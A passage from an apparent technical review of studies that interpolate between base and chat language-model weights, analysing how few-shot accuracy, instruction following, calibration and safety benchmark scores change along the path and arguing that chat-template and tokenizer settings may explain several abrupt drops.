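İrsoy and colleagues mainly studied whether post-training makes models worse at few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains solved examples and the model continues the pattern. They averaged scores across 21 datasets, ranging from general knowledge and reading comprehension to the sentiment of financial news. In all 18 models, the few-shot score peaks below λ = 1. In 17 of them, the peak is higher than the scores of both the base and post-trained models. In the other, Mixtral 8x22B, the base model does best.

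Some of this gain may come from shorter answers. Several of the datasets are scored by word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris", a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.33, because four of the five words that count are extra. Chat models tend to write full sentences, while base models copy the terse style of the examples.

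The table shows what the few-shot peak costs in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with the chat model, for nine of the models.

| Model | λ at the peak | Base few-shot score | Chat few-shot score | Peak few-shot score | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.625 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.75 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | −5.3 |
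| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.625 | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.375 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.625 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | −8.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.375 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.2 | −14.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.5 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | −15.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.25 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | −16.6 |

The losses differ partly because the models peak at different values of λ. Among the 17 models with a measured loss, the average is 3.0 points for those that peak at λ = 0.75, 5.9 at 0.625, 9.4 at 0.5, 10.3 at 0.375 and 11.7 at 0.25. Each average covers different models, so the averages don't show how any one model changes with λ, but they suggest a gradual decline.

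Large models can get most of the few-shot gain with almost no loss in win rate. İrsoy and colleagues looked for the best few-shot score attainable while lowering the win rate by at most 1% in relative terms, such as from 40% to 39.6%. Within this limit, Llama-3 70B does best at λ = 0.625, where its few-shot score is 4.9% above the chat model's, about 85% of its peak gain. Llama-2 70B gains 5.9% at the same λ, and Llama-3.3 70B gains 1.7% at λ = 0.75. In a few models, the win rate rises slightly somewhere between λ = 0.6 and 1.

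A flat stretch near the chat end is what logit averaging predicts for behaviour that post-training has fixed firmly. Smaller models often lack it.

### Pass rates on IFEval

Hu and colleagues ran IFEval without solved examples, at steps of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of prompts that models merged with SLERP passed under strict scoring.

| Model | λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
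|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4 | 60.8 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 26.4 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 51.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 48.4 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 23.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
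| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.8 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 7.8 |

The two larger Gemma models keep nearly all of their score at λ = 0.9, then fall steeply at lower λ. The 12-billion-parameter model also holds its score beyond the chat model's weights, passing 75.4% of prompts at λ = 1.1. Qwen2.5-7B instead loses 15 points in the first step and only five more by the midpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B falls almost to its base model's level in the first step.

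Llama-3.1-8B drops most abruptly. It loses 34 points between λ = 1 and 0.9, more than half of the distance to its base model, and declines gradually after that. Hu and colleagues describe merging as "fine-grained control" over the trade-off between alignment and calibration. That is fair for Gemma, but Llama falls from the top of its range to below the midpoint between neighbouring settings.

The same families lose accuracy quickly on MATH, where the model also has to write out its answer. In the first tenth of the path, accuracy on the hardest problems falls from 49.0% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.9% to 15.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma stays at 63.1%.

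### One model on both benchmarks

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, so it gives the best comparison of the two benchmarks. At λ = 0.625, its AlpacaEval win rate has fallen by 5.6 points. Its IFEval score at that λ, interpolated from the neighbouring measurements, is about 26.5%, which is 64% below the chat model's score.

İrsoy and colleagues show the chat models' win rates only in a plot, but their table allows a rough upper bound on the share of its win rate that Llama-3.1 8B lost. Its predecessor, Llama-3 8B, lost 15.8 points, so it must have started with a win rate of at least 15.8%. If Llama-3.1 8B started at least as high, it lost no more than about 35% of its win rate. The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore real for this model. Its size and post-training can't explain the gap, because both are the same in the two studies. The remaining possible explanations are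 how the benchmarks score answers and how the researchers ran them.

### Graded and all-or-nothing scores

IFEval's all-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual decline look steep. If an answer has k independent parts, each right with probability s, all of them are right with probability s^k. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) uses this formula to explain apparent jumps.

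Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used similar reasoning about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow, arguing that many of these jumps come from discontinuous scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this argument alongside later evidence that some jumps remain when the score is continuous.

For IFEval, k is small if each instruction counts as one part. Zhou and colleagues reported GPT-4's scores for both instructions and prompts, and the gap between them fits s^k with k at about 1.5. With the same k, the share of instructions that Llama-3.1-8B obeys would fall from about 81% to 53% in the first tenth of the path. Counting instructions separately would therefore make the drop only a little smaller.

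A single instruction can also be hard to follow, though. A 300-word answer complies with a ban on commas only if the model avoids one at every word. If the probability of avoiding one is 0.999 at each word, the answer passes 74% of the time, and if it is 0.997, the answer passes 41% of the time. A tiny change in this probability would then produce a drop as large as Llama's, and an AlpacaEval judge might not detect any difference between the answers.

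This probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the larger Gemma models are scored on the same strict test and lose at most three points in the first step, from λ = 1 to 0.9. Strict scoring magnifies small changes in behaviour, so either the larger Gemma models change less in that step or something else affects the Llama and Qwen results.

### Model size and post-training

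Both studies contain evidence that larger models lose instruction following more slowly. At λ = 0.8, the Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have lost 20.7, 10.0 and 5.0 points on IFEval. Four Llama 3 models all reach their few-shot peak at λ = 0.625, where they have lost 8.9 points on AlpacaEval at 1 billion parameters, 8.9 at 3 billion, 5.6 at 8 billion and 0.9 at 70 billion. The smallest models probably start with the lowest win rates, in which case the relative losses differ even more.

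Size explains some of the contrast between the studies, because Hu and colleagues tested nothing above 27 billion parameters and the clearest plateaus on AlpacaEval are in models with 70 billion. Size doesn't explain the differences between families. At λ = 0.8, the Qwen2.5 models show no trend with size, losing 14.4, 12.8 and 13.3 points from smallest to largest. Qwen2.5-7B loses 15 points at the first step and Llama-3.1-8B loses 34, although the two models are nearly the same size.

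Differences in post-training may also affect how much win rate a model loses, as Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3.3 70B suggest. Their base models have the same few-shot score, presumably because they are the same model. At its peak, the Llama-3.1 chat model loses 5.3 points of win rate and the Llama-3.3 one loses 0.9, although the comparison isn't exact because the peaks are at λ = 0.5 and 0.625, respectively. İrsoy and colleagues point out that Meta averaged checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3, and they suspect that this already captured some of the benefit of merging. That would also explain why merging improves Llama 3.3's few-shot score much less than Llama 2's.

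Heavier post-training could make instruction following and safety behaviour either easier or harder to lose. A larger change to the weights makes each step of 0.1 longer, so it can do more damage. But heavier training may also establish a behaviour firmly enough to survive a longer step. Neither group reports the distance between the base and chat weights, which would be easy to measure as a first check.

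### The chat template and other settings

İrsoy and colleagues skipped base models on AlpacaEval when no chat template existed, so they seem to have used the template for every intermediate model. Hu and colleagues followed the standard prompting of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. If only the chat models received the template, it could explain part of the first drop, as it could for their ECE results.

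Their own results give some reason to suspect the settings. The table compares pairs of merging methods that should produce almost the same model.

| Model and method | λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SLERP | 71.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging | 71.4 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 32.7 | 50.1 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
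| Llama-3.1-8B, SLERP | 73.0 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DARE-TIES | 73.0 | 35.6 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 7.8 |

With plain averaging, Qwen2.5-7B's score falls 20 points at λ = 0.8 and stays far below the SLERP version's until it recovers at the midpoint. The two methods agree to within about two points of accuracy on every other benchmark, including MATH, so the weights are unlikely to explain the difference.

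The DARE-TIES curve for Llama is nearly flat from λ = 0.9 to 0.1, with a jump of 37 points at one end and 21 at the other. The curve would have this shape if all the merged models ran under settings that neither parent had. The stop token, like the template, could be one of those settings. Chat models mark the end of a reply with a special token, and if the software doesn't recognise it, the text runs on and can break a word limit or a required ending.

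Some of the variation may be noise between runs. Merging Qwen2.5-1.5B at λ = 0.5 by SLERP and by plain averaging gave identical accuracy and ECE on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, but the IFEval score was 24.8% with SLERP and 20.0% with averaging. A five-point difference is weak evidence about the path, but Llama's 34-point difference is far too large to dismiss as noise.

To find how much of Llama's drop comes from the template, researchers could score the released chat model without it and the merged model at λ = 0.9 with it. If the chat model still passed about 73% of prompts and the merged model about 39%, the drop would have to come from the weights or another setting. Until then, Gemma's IFEval curves are more reliable. They are similar under all three merging methods, and the 12-billion-parameter model's score changes little on either side of λ = 1.

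### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues also used two benchmarks to measure safety along the path for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They describe ToxiGen as a test of generative toxicity, on which a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so a lower score is safer.

| λ | Gemma, ToxiGen | Qwen, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, WMDP |
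|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| 0 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

Both chat models lose 25 to 28 points on ToxiGen in the first tenth of the path. Qwen is then already at its base model's level, and Gemma reaches its own base model's level by the midpoint, after a second decline. Taken at face value, this loss is more abrupt than either model's loss on IFEval, and Gemma's IFEval score hardly changes in that first tenth.

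The ToxiGen score probably measures how accurately the models classify text as hateful or not hateful, rather than how toxic their own text is. Hu and colleagues ran all their tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, which describes *ToxiGen* as this kind of classification task. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also uses ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test and reports accuracy. The label causes confusion elsewhere too. TrustyAI's *Toxicity Measurement*, a tutorial on running the benchmark, treats the same accuracy as a level of toxicity, so that lower is better.

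In the tutorial's example, GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model, gets 43.2% on one version of the score, which is also Gemma's result from λ = 0 to 0.3. Most likely, both models give the same answer to every question, and that answer is right for 43.2% of the statements. Always giving the other answer would then score 56.8%. The merged models at λ = 0.9 are only 1.4 points above that, less than the 1.6-point standard error in TrustyAI's example. They may barely distinguish hateful statements from harmless ones, or they may still rank them correctly but favour one answer so strongly that the score doesn't reflect the ranking.

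A model seems unlikely to forget what hate speech is in one step while its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises. A change of settings between the chat and merged models seems at least as plausible an explanation, particularly since two unrelated families score within 0.1 points of each other. A threshold-free measure, such as how often the model rates a hateful statement as more likely to be hateful than a harmless one, would distinguish lost knowledge from a shifted preference for one answer.

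Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, change much less. Most merged models score slightly higher than either parent, by up to 2.4 points for Gemma and 1.7 for Qwen, in line with their higher accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging does not release dangerous capabilities significantly beyond those of the base model. They add that any merged model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and anyone can already download the base model.

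That argument has two weaknesses. First, a company that replaces its chat model with a merged one needs to know how the merged model compares with the chat model, and the base model's safety is irrelevant to the company's users. Second, the argument treats each risk separately. A merged model can know a little more than the base model and follow instructions much better, so it could help someone with harmful aims more than the base model could.

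### Refusing harmful requests

Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is what most people mean by a chat model's safety training. The most direct evidence on refusals comes from an older paper, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). Peng, Chen and colleagues moved Llama-2-7B between its base and chat weights and found that refusals stayed at the chat model's level over a range of weights near the chat model's. Adding the chat template was enough to make the base model look safer, because the model repeated the template's safety instructions and the keyword check for refusals counted this as one.

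A flat stretch for refusals resembles the AlpacaEval plateaus more than the ToxiGen drop, but one model from 2023 can't show how far such a stretch usually extends. There is also little reason to expect refusals to decline in proportion to λ, since *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that copying more of an aligned model's blocks into its unaligned counterpart sometimes reduces refusals. A sweep on current models would need the same template at every λ and a judge to read the answers, so that repeated safety instructions don't count as refusals. It would also need harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

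## Recovery compared with loss, step by step

Hu and colleagues measured calibration and instruction following on the same merged models, so their scores show how much calibration each model regains and how much instruction following it loses. They plot the two against each other but don't convert them to a common scale. The recovered and lost shares below are new calculations from their published scores for the models merged with SLERP. Calibration is measured by ECE on MMLU-Pro, and instruction following by strict accuracy on IFEval.

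At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3-12B has an ECE of 0.430, between 0.533 for the chat model and 0.024 for the base model. Its IFEval score is 76.16%, between 77.08% and 19.41%. The two shares are

R = (0.533 − 0.430) / (0.533 − 0.024) = 0.103 / 0.509 = 20%

L = (77.08 − 76.16) / (77.08 − 19.41) = 0.92 / 57.67 = 2%.

Each cell in the table gives the recovered share first and the lost share second.

| Model | λ = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
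|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 19% / 19% | 28% / 42% | 39% / 60% | 60% / 71% | 78% / 89% | 94% / 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20% / 2% | 27% / 17% | 36% / 38% | 53% / 51% | 71% / 72% | 89% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31% / 5% | 38% / 8% | 44% / 28% | 59% / 48% | 73% / 66% | 91% / 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% / 79% | 64% / 78% | 70% / 83% | 79% / 89% | 87% / 102% | 96% / 104% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48% / 26% | 58% / 34% | 68% / 26% | 82% / 50% | 92% / 59% | 98% / 94% |
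| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% / 35% | 57% / 32% | 67% / 37% | 78% / 48% | 88% / 73% | 97% / 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% / 52% | 100% / 62% | 104% / 68% | 108% / 76% | 105% / 83% | 103% / 90% |

A coin toss between the parents that picks the chat model with probability λ loses, on average, a share 1 − λ of the instruction following and recovers at least the same share of the calibration. A merged model therefore does worse on these two measures than a coin toss between its parents if it loses a larger share of the instruction following than it recovers of the calibration. Qwen2.5-1.5B does worse at every λ, and Gemma-3-4B does worse at λ = 0.8 and below.

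The two larger Gemma models do much better at first. At λ = 0.8, the 27-billion-parameter model has recovered 38% of its calibration and lost 8% of its instruction following. Between λ = 0.8 and 0.6, however, it recovers only another 13 percentage points of calibration and loses another 39 of instruction following. The 12-billion-parameter model has a similar drop one step earlier, recovering 15 points and losing 36 between λ = 0.9 and 0.7. From there to λ = 0.3, its recovery and loss are about equal, at roughly 35 points each.

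Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have their best trade-off around λ = 0.7, because their IFEval scores fall sharply in the first step and then barely change for several steps. Llama-3.1-8B recovers almost all of its calibration in the first step but loses half of its instruction following. Ten steps are too few to show whether Llama has a better trade-off between λ = 0.9 and 1.

The 2% loss for Gemma-3-12B can't be distinguished from zero, because the standard error of its IFEval score is 1.8 points, or about 3% of the gap between its parent models. But recovery exceeds loss early in the move toward the base model with more than one merging method. At λ = 0.9, plain averaging recovers 20% and loses 4%, and DARE-TIES recovers 17% and loses 6%.

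### Confidence inside the path

The first step away from the chat model stands out more clearly in confidence than in ECE. The table shows Gemma-3-12B's mean confidence on MMLU-Pro, estimated as accuracy plus ECE. It also shows the log-odds of that confidence. Under logit averaging, the log-odds for any single question should change evenly along the path.

| λ | Accuracy + ECE | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
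| 0 | 0.448 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.614 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.844 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.931 | 2.61 |

Between λ = 0.1 and 0.9, each step of 0.1 adds 0.20 to 0.22 to the log-odds. The last step, to the released chat model, adds 0.91. An average over thousands of questions doesn't have to follow the line that theory predicts for one question, so a fit this close is partly luck. Still, the prediction that overconfidence fades slowly at first describes the merged models well, though it fails at the released chat model.

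All seven models have this break. The step from λ = 0.9 to 1 raises the log-odds at least about four times as much as the step before it, and nearly ten times as much in Gemma-3-27B.

Much of the favourable exchange between recovery and loss depends on the break. If Gemma-3-12B's line continued at the same slope to λ = 1, the chat model's mean confidence would be 0.87 and its ECE 0.47. Relative to those values, the merged models would have recovered 9% at λ = 0.9 (for 2% lost), 27% at 0.7 (for 38% lost) and 46% at 0.5 (for 51% lost). The first step would still recover more than it lost, but by λ = 0.7 the model would have lost more than it recovered, making it clearly worse than a coin toss. So it matters a great deal whether the break comes from the weights or from some difference in how Hu and colleagues tested the released models.

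### The chat template

The break separates all the released chat models from all the merged models with λ below 1, so any setting that differed between the two groups would produce a break there. The most obvious candidate is the chat template, because neither the published paper nor an earlier version from October 2025 specifies whether the merged models received one.

Someone who followed the rules of the Open LLM Leaderboard exactly, whose settings Hu and colleagues adopted, could easily have tested the chat models with a chat template and the merged models without one. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, tells users in its *Leaderboards documentation* to switch on the template for "instruction models". The documentation lists merged models as a separate type and gives no instruction for them. In 2024, leaderboard staff told a developer that the leaderboard assumed chat models needed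 templates, but that people submitting a model could turn the setting off (*State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, a discussion started by pankajmathur).

Llama-3.1-8B allows a direct check. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, another user, tanliboy, tested the released chat model both ways with the same evaluation software as Hu and colleagues.

| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, strict, by prompt |
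|---|---|
| Released chat model with template (tanliboy) | 73.2% |
| Released chat model, λ = 1 (Hu and colleagues) | 73.0% |
| Released chat model without template (tanliboy) | 44.6% |
| Merged model, λ = 0.9 (Hu and colleagues) | 39.2% |
| Merged model, λ = 0.8 (Hu and colleagues) | 32.5% |

Hu and colleagues almost certainly used the template when testing the chat model. Their score is within 0.2 points of tanliboy's score with the template and 28 points above tanliboy's score without it. The two sets of results also agree closely on BBH (50.7% in both) and GPQA (29.1% and 28.9%).

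The merged model's score at λ = 0.9 is much closer to the 44.6% that the chat model gets without a template. If Hu and colleagues also tested the merged models without one, 44.6% is the fair starting point, and the scores fall by 5, 7 and 4 points over the first three steps. The lost share at λ = 0.9 would then be 15% instead of 52%, and about 29 of the 34 points that Llama loses in the first step would come from the missing template rather than the change in its weights. The two runs by tanliboy used slightly different versions of the task, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 29 points.

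Drops of this size are common when chat models lose their template. In *Question*, Yuma42 noticed that the leaderboard listed one 8-billion-parameter model twice, with IFEval scores of 41 and 75 but otherwise matching results. Staff replied that the lower score came from a run without the template. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) reports a controlled comparison of seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The template raised the IFEval scores of all seven, including a 39-point gain for Zephyr-7B. The 95% confidence intervals were about 3 to 4 points either side.

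Gemma seems to depend on the template much less than Llama, which scored poorly without one. In the same discussion, tanliboy reports a score of 76 for Gemma-2-9B's chat model without a template. Gemma-2 is an older generation, and the post doesn't name the exact measure. But if Gemma-3 behaves similarly, a missing template would barely lower its IFEval scores, which matches the pattern in Hu and colleagues' results. The flat start of Gemma's curve is therefore not evidence that the merged models had a template.

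The likely effect for Qwen is harder to guess, since a template can also lower scores. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that a modified Qwen2.5-7B performed much worse after the leaderboard reran it with the template. pankajmathur's 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 out of 100 on MMLU-Pro with a template, but answered 36% of questions correctly in a run without one. The wrong format can evidently cause a large drop in multiple-choice scores as well as IFEval scores.

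### Could the template explain the drop in ECE?

According to *Chat Templates*, the guide to the lm-evaluation-harness software that Hu and colleagues used, switching on the template changes the markup around a question, turns the solved examples into alternating conversation turns, and removes the space between the prompt and the answer. Many models have different tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space in front, so the software may read the probability of a different token than it would without the template.

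The effects on ECE on MMLU are small, however (0.023 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.049 for Llama-3.1-8B). *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found an even smaller effect. When the prompt included solved examples, chat models had similar accuracy and ECE on MMLU with and without the conversation format. MMLU-Pro also comes with solved examples, so this is evidence against the template as the main cause of the break in ECE. However, the models in that study are several generations old, and MMLU is easier than MMLU-Pro and has fewer answer options.

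A rough correction hardly changes Llama's recovery of calibration. If about half of the rise in ECE remained without the template, as on MMLU, the chat model's ECE on MMLU-Pro would be about 0.127, and the merged model at λ = 0.9 would still have recovered 93% of the gap. So Llama's recovery of calibration may be real, while its loss of instruction following in the first step is probably mostly an artefact. In that case, the step would recover about 93% of the calibration gap for a loss of about 15% in instruction following, instead of 96% for 52%. That would be the best exchange in the table.

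The break also affects one of the study's accuracy results. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises almost without interruption up to λ = 0.9, then drops by five points in the released chat model. Hu and colleagues count this difference as a gain from merging, but the prompt format could instead have lowered the released model's accuracy. Such a drop would be unusual, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that the template raises accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average, though pankajmathur's model had a far larger one.

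Measurements of diversity have the same weakness. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates reduce the diversity of a model's answers, and that raising the temperature adds less diversity with a full template than with a simple prompt. If the merged models ran without a template on NoveltyBench, some of the variety at λ = 0.9 would come from the prompt. In the same study, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each AlpacaEval question, the picks were better with the template than with the simple prompt. Removing the template can thus make answers both more diverse and worse, which is the trade-off that Hu and colleagues attribute to merging.

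### Tokenizers and the end of an answer

A merged model also needs a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the merging software has to take it from one of the parents. A 2024 version of Arcee's *mergekit*, the library that Hu and colleagues used, by default copied the tokenizer of whichever model the user named as the base. If the user named none, as plain averaging allows, the software copied it from the first model on the list, so the order of the models in the configuration file could decide which tokenizer the merged model received. The current version of *mergekit* also has an optional setting for the merged model's chat template.

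The tokenizer matters because its files usually specify the token that ends a text, and a base model and its chat model often use different end tokens. The IFEval settings printed in Hugging Face's comparison of templates include only one other stopping rule, a limit of 1,280 tokens. With the wrong end token, the model could therefore finish its answer and keep generating until it reaches that limit.

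Qwen2.5-7B's scores suggest that something like this happened. The table gives IFEval accuracy for the two merging methods that should produce nearly identical weights.

| λ | SLERP | Plain averaging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 31.1 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 23.1 | −12.4 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 | +2.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.9 | 27.0 | −17.9 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 50.1 | −1.3 |
| 0.6 | 53.4 | 32.7 | −20.7 |
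| 0.7 | 55.8 | 34.0 | −21.8 |
| 0.8 | 58.0 | 36.4 | −21.6 |
| 0.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 | +0.2 |

As λ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the plain-averaging score goes from 43 to 27, then 50, then 33. The plain-averaging scores appear to form two smooth curves rather than one noisy one, as they would if some of the models were run under one setting and the rest under another. Each score differs from its SLERP counterpart by either less than 3 points or more than 12, and the five low scores rise steadily with λ, from 23 to 36. Qwen2.5-3B has two similar outliers, at λ = 0.6 and 0.7, which are 13 and 18 points below their SLERP counterparts.

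Random variation between runs is a poor explanation. The printed settings use greedy decoding, so the same model should give nearly the same answers each time. Hugging Face warns only that results may "vary slightly" with batch size. A tokenizer or stop-token setting would also explain why these models' multiple-choice scores look normal, since those tests don't require the model to finish an answer.

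The setting, whatever it was, can move Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score by about 20 points without any real change in the weights. That is more than the 15 points the model loses in the first step of the SLERP path. No lost share in the Qwen2.5-7B row is therefore safe to use, including the 35% at λ = 0.9, because all of them are measured from the same chat model.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has a similar pattern on the hardest MATH problems. Its accuracy halves in the first step, from 21.8% to 10.3%, and then stays between 9.9% and 10.7% down to λ = 0.3. If moving a tenth of the way toward the base model had destroyed half of the model's ability, it would be odd for the next six steps to have almost no effect. ToxiGen scores also drop abruptly between λ = 1 and 0.9. Because calibration, mathematics and hate speech classification all worsen sharply in the same interval, a shared cause in the testing procedure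 becomes more plausible.

### Past the chat model

Hu and colleagues set λ above 1 for Gemma-3-12B to see whether exaggerating the changes from post-training would strengthen the chat model's abilities. The table includes λ = 0.9 and 1 for comparison.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 0.84 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 0.93 | 77.1% |
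| 1.1 | 38.4% | 0.548 | 0.93 | 75.4% |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 0.565 | 0.93 | 71.4% |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 0.90 | 58.8% |
| 1.8 | 17.8% | 0.670 | 0.85 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 0.79 | 10.4% |

On this side there is no trade-off, because calibration and instruction following both get worse. At λ = 2 the model passes fewer IFEval prompts than the base model does, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro is close to chance. The model's confidence stays at 0.93 up to λ = 1.2 and then falls, but ECE increases because accuracy falls faster. Hu and colleagues describe the larger ECE as growing overconfidence, although the confidence itself doesn't grow.

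Post-training aims for good instruction following at λ = 1, so the IFEval score should peak near there. Close to the top of a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a small step in either direction barely lowers the score. Confidence has no similar peak there, so the same step can change it more. This may be why the first steps back recover so much for so little loss in the larger Gemma models, and it would also explain why the loss accelerates between λ = 0.9 and 0.7.

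The confidence of the models past λ = 1 is the best evidence that part of the break is real, because those models are merged too. Extending the steady line from the merged models below λ = 1 would put mean confidence at 0.89 at λ = 1.1 and 0.91 at λ = 1.2, but it is actually 0.93 at both. The pattern is the same on GPQA, where ECE rises by 0.126 from λ = 0.9 to 1 but by only 0.025 from 1 to 1.1, and on BBH, where it rises by 0.065 and then 0.014.

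If every merged model ran without a template, including those past λ = 1, averaging the ECEs of the chat model's two neighbours (0.430 and 0.548) gives an estimate of 0.489 for the chat model without a template. The template would then have added 0.044 to the chat model's ECE, an increase within the range measured on MMLU. The first step would recover 13% of the gap instead of 20%, still for a loss of about 2%.

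But Hu and colleagues ran the models past λ = 1 in a separate experiment with another merging method, task arithmetic, which adds a multiple of the weight changes to the base model. They might have used a different tokenizer or template for it. If so, that change could account for the whole break, and the 9% estimate from the log-odds line would be the better one. Based on the three figures, the first tenth of the path seems to recover between 9% and 20% of Gemma-3-12B's lost calibration, compared with 10% if the return were steady.

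### The measurement that would decide

The easiest test is to run the merging software at exactly λ = 1, which produces a model with the chat model's weights but a merged model's tokenizer, template and other files. If Gemma-3-12B then had an ECE near 0.47 on MMLU-Pro, and Llama-3.1-8B scored around 45% on IFEval, the breaks would come from the settings. If the scores matched those of the released models, the breaks would have to come from the weights.

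A finer sweep from λ = 0.9 to 1, in steps of 0.01, would then show the shape of whatever remains. All the models should use the same template, tokenizer and stop token, and a second run without the template would measure its effect at each λ. A network's answer probabilities are continuous functions of its weights, so mean confidence must change continuously with λ. On Gemma-3-12B's log-odds line, it would rise from 0.844 to 0.869, or about 0.0025 per step. If the released model's 0.931 comes from its weights, mean confidence has to rise by 0.087 over those ten steps, and the sweep would show at which steps it does so.

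The researchers should store and run these models in 32-bit precision. Hu and colleagues ran theirs in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If post-training changed a weight of that size by 0.002, a step of 0.01 would move it by only 0.00002, and rounding would undo the change. After a few more steps, the weight would jump to the next available value. A sweep this fine in BF16 could therefore hide small changes and introduce small jumps caused by rounding.

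MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, enough to measure ECE and mean confidence precisely at such small steps. IFEval has 541 prompts, which could easily confirm or rule out Llama's 34-point drop but are too few to trace the small early changes in the Gemma curves. To measure those changes, researchers could compare the same prompts at neighbouring values of λ and count how many switch from pass to fail and how many switch back. They could also extend the sweep to λ = 1.1 to test whether instruction following peaks at the chat model while confidence is still changing.

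## Experiments that change the starting checkpoint or restore only some layers

Interpolating between a base model and its released chat model covers all of post-training and moves every layer by the same fraction. If diversity returns, the experiment can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had removed it, or which layers brought it back. Some researchers have isolated one stage of training by averaging a trained model with a later checkpoint instead of the base model. Others have returned only some layers to their pre-trained weights.

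### Averaging across reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, on conversations and then trained it for reward. Their path connects the models before and after this last stage, so it covers only reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each of the ten rounds of their main experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

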